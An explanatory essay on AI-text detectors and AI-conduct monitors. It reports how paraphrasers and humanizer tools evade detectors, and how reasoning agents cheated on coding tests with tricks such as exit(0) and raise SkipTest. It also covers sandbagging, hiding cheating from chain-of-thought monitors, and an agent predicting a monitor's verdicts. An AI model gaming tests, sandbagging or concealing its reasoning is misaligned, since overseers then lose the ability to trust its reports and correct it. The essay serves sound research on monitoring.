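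OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure its miss rate on open-ended real work. The invented example shows why this is difficult. After a single check at a 1% false-positive rate, ten harmful runs remain among the about 9.9 million that the monitor did not flag. Someone reading those runs in random order would read about 900,000, on average, to find the first harmful one. False alarms are easier to measure because they are all among the flagged runs, which people already review.

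A developer can instead plant harmful runs and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI did this in a test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code. Its latest monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI said the test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real use. Planted misconduct is also only a guess at what a model would do if it were trying to escape notice. Detector developers have less of this problem, because the machine-written essays they generate for a test are the same kind of text the detector is meant to catch.

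## Rewriting text to avoid detection

The essays that a developer generates to test a detector stop being representative once users disguise their own. The simplest disguise is a paraphrase. "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday" and "On Tuesday, councillors voted against the proposal" report the same event in different words. Evasion is easy because a detector has little to go on except the wording, which users can change while keeping the meaning that makes the text useful.

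Paraphrasing doesn't always prevent detection, since the rewriter is usually a language model whose writing has its own patterns. In one experiment in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small chatbot model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's answers, which made them easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* attributes this to the rewriter adding its own patterns to ChatGPT's. If Xu and colleagues are right that detectors respond to traces of instruction tuning, a rewrite helps avoid detection only when it removes more of those traces than it adds.

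### The paraphrase experiments of 2023

Sadasivan and colleagues also measured how paraphrasing affects real detectors, in the same paper as their bound on AUROC. They reported that it lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.252, which means that DetectGPT usually rated the paraphrased machine text as more human than text written by a person. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, a classifier trained to detect GPT-2 text, went from catching 100% of machine texts to catching 60%.

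Those figures come from the paper's introduction, and the detailed results are less uniform. After a single rewrite, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.598, slightly better than guessing. The fall to 0.252 probably comes from a harsher test, in which the attacker rewrote each passage several times and kept the version the detector scored as most human. How far the trained classifier's performance fell depended heavily on the generator and the kind of text. The table gives its detection rate at 1% false positives.

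| Machine texts | Unmodified | One rewrite | Best of five or ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, news | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-2 Medium, medical | 90% | 61% | 45% |
| OPT-1.3B, news | 96% | 48% | 24% |

The rewriter in these tests had 222 million parameters, fewer than the generators GPT-2 Medium (355 million) and OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion). Evasion therefore did not need a model stronger than the generator, at least if strength is measured by size. The rewriter was also smaller than the RoBERTa detector (about 356 million), so a small model helped text get past a larger detector. This is close to the reverse of the situation described in the argument about weak monitors.

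Sadasivan and colleagues paid people to rate the quality of rewritten passages from 1 to 5. The raters gave 70% of the passages a 4 or 5 for preserving the meaning, but a 4 allowed some minor factual details to differ, and only about a third of the passages got a 5. For grammar, 89% got a 4 or 5. These passages came from DIPPER, a rewriter with 11 billion parameters. For the 222-million-parameter model, the only quality measure was perplexity, which rose moderately but doesn't show whether the rewriting preserved the meaning.

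Another of their tests comes closer to having a smaller model produce rewrites of acceptable quality. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rewrote text written by the 13-billion-parameter version. The most accurate detector in that test, a simple threshold on the text's probability, caught 99% of the originals, 65% after one rewrite and 48% after five. In a separate rating study, people gave 83% of the smaller Llama's rewrites a 4 or 5 for preserving meaning, though the original text came from a different generator.

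*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model trained on different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators' versions of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other. At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of GPT-2's texts before rewriting and 4.6% after the heaviest rewriting. The detection rate of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier fell from 30% to 16% on text from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.5. That model has about 16 times as many parameters as DIPPER. By an automatic measure of similarity, 88% to 99% of the rewrites of Wikipedia-style text stayed at least as close to the original as one human paraphrase typically is to another.

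Some of these detectors were already inaccurate on text that hadn't been rewritten. The early version of GPTZero that Krishna and colleagues tested caught only 14% of GPT-2's unmodified texts. Its failure on rewritten text is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of rewriting than the fall in DetectGPT's detection rate.

Rewriting also damages watermarks, which are patterns in a generator's word choices that a detector recognises using a secret key. Sadasivan and colleagues found that one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER cut the detection rate for a watermark from 99.8% to 80.7%, and that five rounds brought it below 20%. The key can't help once another model has replaced most of the generator's words.

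### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that compares content rather than style. The company that runs the generator stores all of the generator's output. When someone submits a suspicious text, a search program finds the stored output closest in content and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Because a paraphrase keeps the content, it should still match its original.

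Tests of this search used two stores of 15 million model outputs each, one with text like that in old books and the other with text like Wikipedia articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, the search caught 97% of the paraphrased book texts and 80% of the Wikipedia ones. A conventional search formula based on shared words did better than a neural network that compared meanings. The store, like a watermark key, adds evidence from outside the text, so the bound on AUROC doesn't limit this method.

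The search gets harder as the store grows, because more human texts resemble something in it. Expanding the store from 1 million to 15 million outputs reduced detection of the Wikipedia paraphrases from 90% to 80%. A popular chatbot may produce 15 million answers in a few days, so the rate for a full-sized store could be considerably lower. The method also works badly on very short texts, and it caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words.

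Krishna and colleagues also noted that a search service could leak information about other people's conversations, needs someone to maintain it, and can't cover models that people run on their own computers. Sadasivan and colleagues found that rewriting text five times in succession reduced the search service's detection rate to below 60%. They also showed that a malicious teacher could frame a student by having the chatbot paraphrase the student's essay. This would put a near copy in the store, and the search would then flag the student's original, as it did every time in their experiment.

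### Imitating a named author

A generator can also disguise its writing from the start, without a separate rewriter. Epoch AI tested this in 2026 with 99 well-known authors, split equally between bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each read samples of every author's work and wrote a new piece in that author's style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain request of a few words. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain passages, all about 500 words long.

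Epoch AI ran them through Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The table shows the miss rates, which include "Mixed" verdicts.

| Detector | Plain request | Imitation, all | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Asking for a particular style was enough to raise the miss rate from almost zero to between 10% and 18%. The same models wrote both sets of text on the same topics, so neither the models' ability nor the topics can explain the difference.

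Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors. Perhaps its conventions leave less room for the habits that reveal an assistant's writing, but the study did not test this. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, compared with four of Claude's and five of GPT-5.5's. With only 33 passages in each group, these rates are imprecise, but the gap between Gemini and the other two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

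No generator was best at evading every detector. Gemini's imitations got past Pangram and GPTZero most often, while GPT-5.5's did best against Originality.ai, which missed 27% of them. Mismatches between a generator's habits and what a particular detector has learned seem to explain this better than general ability, which should favor the same model each time.

The authors' fame may have made imitation easier, since the generators were probably trained on much more of their work than the samples supplied. A student who wants an essay in their own style may not have this advantage. Epoch AI also tested only imitation, not paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, which could make detection even harder.

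### Commercial rewriting tools and their cost

Companies now sell rewriting tools, usually called humanizers, that are meant to make machine text pass as human. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them barely affected Pangram. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that another, Undetectable AI, got nearly all the machine text they tested past both Pangram and GPTZero. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each of 642 published abstracts, two by editing the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Depending on the period the abstracts came from, Pangram 3.2 missed 14% to 19% of these versions and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After the texts had gone through Undetectable AI, both detectors missed at least 96%.

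Other results for the same tool are hard to reconcile with this. Pangram reports catching 90.3% of the tool's output in an earlier test. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses data from a public leaderboard and reports that in October 2026 seven commercial detectors gave the tool's output, on average, only a 13% probability of being human. These tests used different versions of the tool and the detectors, and different texts. Karr and colleagues used short academic abstracts, while the leaderboard uses essays, news, emails and marketing copy. A high or low detection rate for one tool on one kind of text evidently doesn't carry over to others.

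The comparisons that vendors publish don't settle the matter either, because each vendor cites one that favors its own detector. GPTZero reports that its detector catches 92% of rewritten text and Pangram 3.2 catches 68%. Pangram cites a benchmark by Russell and colleagues, which gives 97% for Pangram's best model and 46% for GPTZero.

Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that Gemini had edited without seeing the article. The edits were fairly heavy, since the prompt asked Gemini for more than corrected grammar. Even so, Pangram was far more likely to flag an AI-polished abstract than one that had also been run through the rewriting tool. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the tool had preserved the abstracts' scientific meaning.

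Wang and colleagues compared 20 machine-written texts that contained numbers, names or quoted phrases with versions rewritten by 11 commercial tools. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the texts. Most changes were to phrases in quotation marks, many of which were sample sentences or terms rather than someone's actual words. But ten of the 11 tools also changed or dropped a number or name in at least 20% of the texts. An overall similarity score can miss such errors, because changing one date leaves nearly all of the text the same.

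The tools that evaded detectors best tended to preserve fewer details, but with only 11 tools, this could be due to chance. Undetectable AI, the least successful at evasion on the leaderboard, altered details in 55% of the texts. An openly available rewriter with 12 billion parameters kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in a different set of texts, from US government agencies. So rewriting tools often alter details, but these results don't suggest that evasion requires it.

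Rewriting also harms style. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, sorted 19 rewriting tools into three groups by quality. They then asked GPT-4o whether the machine-written original or the rewrite was more fluent. It chose the rewrite 26% of the time for the best group, 15% for the middle one and 3% for the worst, where 50% would mean no loss. The worst tools inserted invented citations, strings of question marks and nonsensical sentences. A student might accept a modest loss of fluency, but probably not a made-up reference that a teacher could look up.

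### Training detectors on rewritten text

Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram Labs, and their main aim was to build a detector that recognises rewritten text. They ran human and machine texts through some of the better rewriting tools and added the results to the detector's training data with the original labels, so a rewritten human text still counted as human. This trained the detector to ignore the effects of rewriting. Otherwise, it might have learned that anything rewritten is machine-made. Rewritten texts made up less than 1% of the training data, although the detector was trained on each of them many times.

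In the paper, detection of rewritten student essays at the default threshold rose from 73.1% to 97.5%. The false-positive rate also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays would go from about 27 false accusations to 340. The company's announcement, *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* (Masrour, 2025), reports a detection rate of over 90% for the version it released.

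Part of the improvement therefore came from the new detector flagging more text of every kind. When Masrour and colleagues set both versions to a false-positive rate of 5%, the old one caught 95.7% of the rewritten essays and the new one caught 98.3%. The extra training still removed more than half of the remaining misses, but the gain was much smaller than a rise from 73% to 97% suggests. The old detector could already tell most rewritten machine text from human text, but its threshold was too high to flag some of it.

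Thresholds also explain an apparent contradiction in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tested nine detectors. Paraphrasing machine text raised the AUROC of five detectors, yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. Binoculars' AUROC, for example, rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%. Simple changes to individual characters hurt the detectors more than paraphrasing did, but cleaning up the text before running them could undo two of the three most damaging alterations.

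The same test also applied each alteration to human texts. Detectors meant to flag 1% of human writing flagged up to 98% of these altered texts. People who run their own essays through a rewriting tool, perhaps because they fear being falsely accused of using AI, may therefore make a false accusation more likely.

A rewriter can reduce detection without trying to fool anyone. *ARB* (2026), which introduces a collection of rewritten texts, cites an experiment in which trained detectors scored almost perfectly on ChatGPT's answers but 12 to 13 percentage points lower when the answers had been translated, summarized or paraphrased.

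### Training a generator against a detector

A more determined attacker can use the detector's scores to train the generator or the rewriter. Masrour and colleagues tried a mild form of this against their own detector. They collected rewritten essays that had fooled it and trained a version of GPT-4o to rewrite text in the same way. The detector still caught 93.2% of the resulting essays at its default threshold. The rewriter was trained for only one round on successful examples, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would do if the attacker kept adjusting the rewriter to its responses.

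*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) tested a more direct method on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For each request, the model wrote two answers and was trained to favour the kind that a detector scored as more human. Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC on the model's Reddit comments from 0.65 to 0.35. The AUROC of Binoculars, which also relies on word probabilities, fell from 0.66 to 0.34, although Binoculars was not used in the training.

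The AUROC of a third detector, StyleDetect, barely fell, from 0.97 to 0.96. StyleDetect uses a neural network trained to recognise which texts share a human author, and it compares a new text's style with 100 examples of the generator's ordinary writing. The examples alone don't explain its success, because a detector that used the same 100 examples to compare meaning instead of style reached only 0.66. Even when StyleDetect itself was the judge in training, its AUROC stayed at 0.96. The training had taught the models to avoid certain probable words but hadn't given them the style of any real person.

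Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that does imitate individual people. They trained it first to copy an author's style from examples, then to avoid a detector that they had trained on the rewriter's output. None of the nine detectors they tried, including StyleDetect, could reliably identify its rewrites from a single text. The rewrites took several seconds each to produce and kept the meaning somewhat less well than ordinary paraphrases, with a similarity score of 0.85 against 0.93, but neither drawback would deter many attackers.

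Detection improved again when the detectors averaged their scores over several texts from the same source, as the calculation by Chakraborty and colleagues would predict. Five blog posts were enough to detect the rewriter, which had trained only on Reddit comments, but on Reddit it remained hard to detect even with 50 comments. A platform can often pool that many posts from one account, and a school may keep a student's earlier essays.

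Pooling helps less if only some of the texts are machine-written. If a student has a machine write one essay in ten, the average score moves a tenth as far as it would if all ten were machine-written. Averaging ten scores reduces chance variation by a factor of only about three, so the machine-written essay is harder to detect from the average than from its own score.

### Who applies the pressure

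In schools and publishing, attempts to evade detectors come mainly from the people submitting text. They can test a text on a public detector before handing it in, and nobody learns about the failed attempts. If a detector catches 90% of rewrites and its verdicts on them are independent, a student who privately tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes.

A monitored AI agent usually can't make attempts without consequences. If each action goes through the monitor, the first one has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, and further attempts add to the evidence. The agent would be in the student's position only if it could consult the monitor, run a copy of it or predict its verdicts well. A highly capable model might be able to predict the verdicts, which is a reason to keep the details of a monitor secret.

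Separate rewriting tools work on homework because a teacher sees only the final essay. They matter less for monitoring, because a developer can read what its own model wrote before anyone else alters it. Epoch AI's experiment is closer to what a monitor might face, because the generator disguised its own writing as it wrote. But those models had been asked to imitate someone. A monitored model would need its own reason to hide something, and changing the style of its messages would not change what its actions do.

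The third source of pressure is training, and the developer may be the one applying it. Penalising a model whenever the monitor raises an alarm can teach it to hide misbehaviour and can make its written reasoning less revealing. A developer could produce a similar effect without training on the monitor's scores. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it may have chosen the version that behaves best or the one that is best at hiding misbehaviour.

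One precaution is to keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for checks. This could work, but the second monitor has to use different evidence from the first. StyleDetect still recognised models that had learned to fool Fast-DetectGPT, while Binoculars did not, because it relied on much the same evidence as Fast-DetectGPT. Using different evidence is still no guarantee, since the style-imitating rewriter got past detectors of several kinds that had played no part in its training.

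A teacher can't stop students from trying to fool a detector, but a developer can decide not to train its model on the monitor's scores, since that training could teach the model to fool the monitor. The developer then gives up an easy way to discourage the behaviour that the monitor correctly flags.

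## What a monitor of conduct can see

Misconduct has to have an effect, even though a text may carry no sign of who wrote it. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing a set of tests. To pass without solving the problem, the agent has to skip the tests, change them or copy out the expected answers. Each of these leaves a trace in the agent's commands or files, whichever model the agent runs on.

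A monitor still has to detect such traces and interpret them correctly. Whether a weak model can do that depends partly on whether checking work is easier than producing it, a question researchers dispute.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than doing it. If so, a weak model could judge work that it could not have produced. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes a long time but checking a solution takes very little.

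Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees judging the same papers still agreed on 77% of the decisions, which Leike considers high. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them. Reviewers can evidently recognise quality in a small fraction of the time it takes to write a paper, but not very reliably.

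Leike also gives exceptions to the principle that checking is usually easier than producing. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a given squiggle is your signature. That judgment is about origin, and so is the one a text detector has to make. Someone who accepts the principle therefore has no particular reason to expect it to hold for text detection, and the failures of detectors are poor evidence against it.

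John Wentworth rejects the principle in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as an example. Wentworth expects that anyone who researched a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator in depth would usually find a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers miss the flaw because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. Wentworth expects people who delegate research to AI to accept flawed work for the same reason. One commenter disputed the example, replying that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features.

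Someone checking a Sudoku solution knows exactly what to check, while someone buying a refrigerator has no list of possible flaws. A monitor is somewhere in between, because its developer can list some kinds of misconduct in advance, such as tampering with tests, but a model may find others. A model hiding a flaw can also choose where to put it. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. If code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could even be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it.

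One advantage a monitor has over the buyer is that it can flag whatever it doesn't understand. Another commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished work that leaves the checker unsure from work the checker wrongly feels sure about. The first kind is less dangerous, because the checker can reject it or ask for an explanation. A weak monitor that recognised its own limits would therefore raise more false alarms instead of missing more misconduct. But a monitor that misses a trick also won't realise that it has failed to understand something.

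### What a developer can show a monitor

A developer runs the model and can therefore record much more than its final output. The table shows what a monitor might receive in an invented case where an agent has to repair a payment program and can't find a real solution.

| Evidence | What it contains | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | "Fixed. All tests pass." | Nothing suspicious |
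| Test results | 40 of 40 tests passed | Nothing suspicious |
| Tool calls | The agent edited the file that contains the tests | The tests may no longer check anything |
| Chain of thought | "This is hard. I could make the check always succeed." | The agent intended to cheat |

Tool calls are the commands an agent gives to other programs, such as to open a file, run code or send a message. They show what the agent did, but not always why. An agent that edits a test file, for example, may have a good reason. The developer can often check the edits without reading the agent's reasoning, by restoring the original tests and running them on the repaired program. If the program now fails, the agent's edits were hiding a problem.

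The chain of thought is a different kind of evidence, because the model writes it and could leave things out. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect it to be informative anyway. Because language models learn from human text, reasoning in plain language about the task is likely to be the most useful kind, and later training rewards whatever reasoning leads to a successful answer. A model that has written "let me try to skip some of the unit tests" is also more likely to skip them than one that hasn't.

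### GPT-4o as a monitor of a stronger model

Baker and colleagues tested this while OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time. The model had to add features to existing programs so that all the tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, which was much worse at programming. The researchers gave it a general instruction to look for signs that the model had got around the tests instead of writing working code.

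During training, the agent discovered two tricks that worked on almost every task. The command `exit(0)` exploited a bug to exit before all the tests had run, and `raise SkipTest` made the testing program skip tests. Both leave a recognisable phrase in the code, so Baker and colleagues could find the cases with a text search and count how many the monitor had caught. They compared a monitor that saw only the agent's tool calls and final output with one that also saw its chain of thought.

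| What GPT-4o saw | Caught `exit(0)` | Caught `raise SkipTest` | Caught overall | Share of flags that were one of these tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

GPT-4o's overall miss rate as a monitor fell from 40% to 5% when it had access to the agent's reasoning. Without the reasoning, it missed most uses of `exit(0)`, even though a text search could find them. The evidence was presumably in the tool calls, but GPT-4o failed to recognise what it meant. With the reasoning, it could often read the agent's explanation of the plan in plain English.

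A text search is better than GPT-4o at finding a known trick, but someone has to discover the trick first. GPT-4o noticed the `SkipTest` trick before the researchers did. It also caught cheating that worked only on particular tasks, such as writing empty placeholder functions where the tests were weak or decompiling leftover files that contained the correct solution. Baker and colleagues had no independent count of these cases, so they could not calculate how many the monitor missed. They report only that they came across few cheats it had not flagged.

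The last column of the table likely understates the share of flags that were correct, because some of the remaining 19% to 23% were probably for other kinds of cheating. But both tricks were very common during this training, and a larger share of flags would be false if cheating were rare.

This is direct evidence that a monitor can catch a model that is better at the task than it is. The monitor's ability still seems to matter, since GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker programmer, caught some of the cheating but far less than GPT-4o.

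A monitor can fail because the agent's reasoning leaves out the necessary information or because the monitor can't understand it. Baker and colleagues illustrate the second case with an agent that reasons in French and a monitor that reads only English. If another monitor succeeds on the same reasoning, the information must have been there. If every available monitor fails, either problem could be the cause. Text detectors can fail for the same two reasons.

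### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises a broader study called *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, so it depends on both the monitor and the model. The study used 13 tests of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's prompt, for example by adding a hint that a professor thinks the answer is B. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model.
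- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** concern something the researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

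OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-positive rate)

The score multiplies the share of guilty cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent ones it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 80% of the guilty cases and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because its false-positive rate is 100%. Random guessing scores at most 0.25. The text classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 would score 0.26 × 0.91, or about 0.24. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of OpenAI's tests, reports only the detection rate for process tests.

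Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can be certain why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose the model chooses B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint must have changed the answer in at least 60 of every 100 runs, or three-quarters of those that ended in B. Some of the other runs would have ended in B anyway, but nobody can tell which. The test therefore gives the monitor a full detection score if it reports an influence in at least three-quarters of the B runs.

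This method can go wrong if the hint has no real effect. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and many useless hints will look slightly effective by chance. The monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an influence that wasn't there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint has a real effect and the rest to score the monitor.

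The correction changed one of the study's results, from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Late in training, a frontier model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was too little of it left to measure. Before the correction, monitorability had appeared to fall at that stage, which would have been a worrying sign that the model was learning to hide its behaviour.

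### Giving a weak monitor more time

OpenAI tested several monitors on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better. Monitors that reason before they answer also did better when they reasoned for longer. A developer can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness by letting it reason for longer.

In another comparison, monitors of o4-mini saw only its reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything. Giving the monitors more time to think improved detection faster when they could see o4-mini's reasoning. A possible explanation is that a monitor soon gets all it can from a list of actions, while a long chain of thought contains more to find.

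In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and final output. There was at least one clear exception. In Scruples, a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even the reasoning revealed very little.

The developer can also make the monitored model easier to read by having it think for longer, which generally made models easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can roughly match a larger one that thinks briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning reveals more. Running the smaller model this way takes more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

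A developer can also question the model afterwards. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave monitors the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. This improved detection, especially when the original reasoning had been short. The answers alone helped less because the models were not very forthcoming. A teacher can also question a student about an essay, but can't read the student's thoughts before the student replies.

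### Weaknesses in the tests

Critics who worked with the released tests in 2026 found that some of them measure the wrong thing. One coding test is supposed to be impossible to pass without cheating. It requires a solution that is, for example, ten times shorter than an existing one. But programmers often write long code because it is easier to read, so a model can sometimes shorten the code enough to meet the limit honestly. The test then counts the honest solution as cheating and penalises a monitor that correctly clears it.

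A stricter limit creates a different problem. If a task requires a complicated program in 20 characters, a model may treat the number as a typo and change it. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is cheating. Mislabelled cases of both sorts can make a monitor look worse than it is.

Comparisons between models are also difficult. An intervention test keeps only the questions on which the hint clearly affects the model being tested, so two models may be tested on different questions, and for some models very few questions remain. Developers already use these tests to compare models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

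The critics' most important objection is that only the outcome-property tests measure how well a monitor detects misconduct. A monitor that notices when a model has used a professor's hint may still fail to notice sabotage. OpenAI itself acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that the results may not carry over to real misbehaviour. But Baker and colleagues also found that monitors detect cheating during real training better when they can read the model's reasoning, so the evidence for giving monitors that access does not come from these tests alone.

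### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

The chain of thought helps a monitor only as long as it remains informative. A model that knew someone was reading its reasoning might try to write something misleading. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tests whether models can control their reasoning well enough to do this. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models ordinary problems and told them how to reason, for example by using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or adding a particular word to every sentence.

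The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, and then continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. Control decreased when models reasoned longer, and in one small open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control slightly.

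A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't maintain an elaborate deception there either. But the test measures only how well a model follows instructions about style. A model with its own reason to hide something might behave differently, and might need to leave out only one incriminating sentence. The result may also be out of date, since Pachocki reported in September 2026 that models had become better at manipulating their reasoning.

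It is also unclear how closely control and monitorability are connected. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship varied with the type of instruction and monitoring test. A low control score therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be informative to a monitor.

A model may not write down its plan even when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, yet the monitor still failed. A model can write down the steps of a calculation without mentioning why it preferred a particular result.

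Reasoning can also become less revealing without the model trying to hide anything. Baker and colleagues found that when training penalises a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI says it avoids putting strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning.

Later training can repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor. They then trained it to make its reasoning more informative about its output. The model made several attempts at each problem and earned a reward when an attempt's reasoning predicted that attempt's output better than the reasoning from the other attempts did. The reward did not depend on the monitor's verdicts, so training did not reward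 the model for fooling any particular monitor.

The share of cheating that the monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model for longer reasoning raised detection to 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the improvement. This is encouraging, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a much more capable model.

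### Misses and false alarms on other kinds of misconduct

The monitors in Baker and colleagues' study looked for one kind of misconduct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on a wider range. It used 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one example of misconduct and one harmless response. Some of the misconduct broke safety rules, for example by including insecure code, some was sycophantic or biased, and some exploited a loophole in the task, which researchers call specification gaming.

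The monitors missed anywhere from less than 10% to about 70% of the misconduct. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The table gives the results for four of the monitors under three kinds of instruction. The first required only a verdict, the second also required quoted evidence for any misconduct, and the third required only a verdict but gave the monitor some labelled examples first.

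| Monitor | Verdict only: misses | Verdict only: false alarms | With evidence: misses | With evidence: false alarms | With examples: misses | With examples: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% | 18% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% | 22% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% | 11% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% | 30% | 29% |

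Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the instructions mainly trades missed misconduct against false alarms. When shown examples, GPT-4o-mini missed half as much misconduct but raised 50% more false alarms. But Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to quote evidence.

These error rates are much worse than those of the best text detectors on undisguised text, so judging conduct is not automatically easier than judging authorship, even though conduct leaves traces. However, most of the monitors were fairly cheap models, and they received only a general instruction to audit the response for safety and integrity. Some of the false alarms may also have been justified. For the questions about harmful requests, Yang and colleagues relied on earlier human judgements of which of two answers was better, and the better answer to a harmful request may still be harmful.

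Detection depended heavily on the kind of misconduct. With the simplest instruction, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations and 33% of the sycophantic or biased responses. Yang and colleagues produced the sycophantic or biased responses by taking questions that a model had answered correctly, adding a misleading remark such as "I'm certain that the answer is D", and keeping the cases in which the model switched to the wrong answer. To be sure that such a response is wrong, a monitor may have to solve the problem itself. This puts a weak monitor at a disadvantage, because some of the problems came from a difficult mathematics competition. A monitor can often recognise insecure code and harmful advice without solving anything.

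More reasoning also seems to help. Of two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the one that reasons before answering missed far less misconduct than the other.

### Training a monitor on known misconduct

Training a text detector on the right examples can greatly improve its accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried the same approach with monitors, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples of secure and insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 15% to 0.3% and its false-positive rate from 40% to 3%.

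On specification gaming in code, the miss rate rose from 43% to 90% after training, which Yang and colleagues present as a failure to generalise. But the false-positive rate on the same tasks fell from 47% to 1%. Before training, the monitor flagged 57% of the gaming and 47% of the harmless code, so it could hardly tell them apart. Afterwards, it flagged 10% and 1%. It raised far fewer flags, but they were far more informative, an improvement that the miss rate alone does not show.

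Even so, a monitor that misses 90% of a type of misconduct offers little protection against it. A developer can't train a monitor on tricks that no model has yet tried, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training on known tricks is an imperfect substitute.

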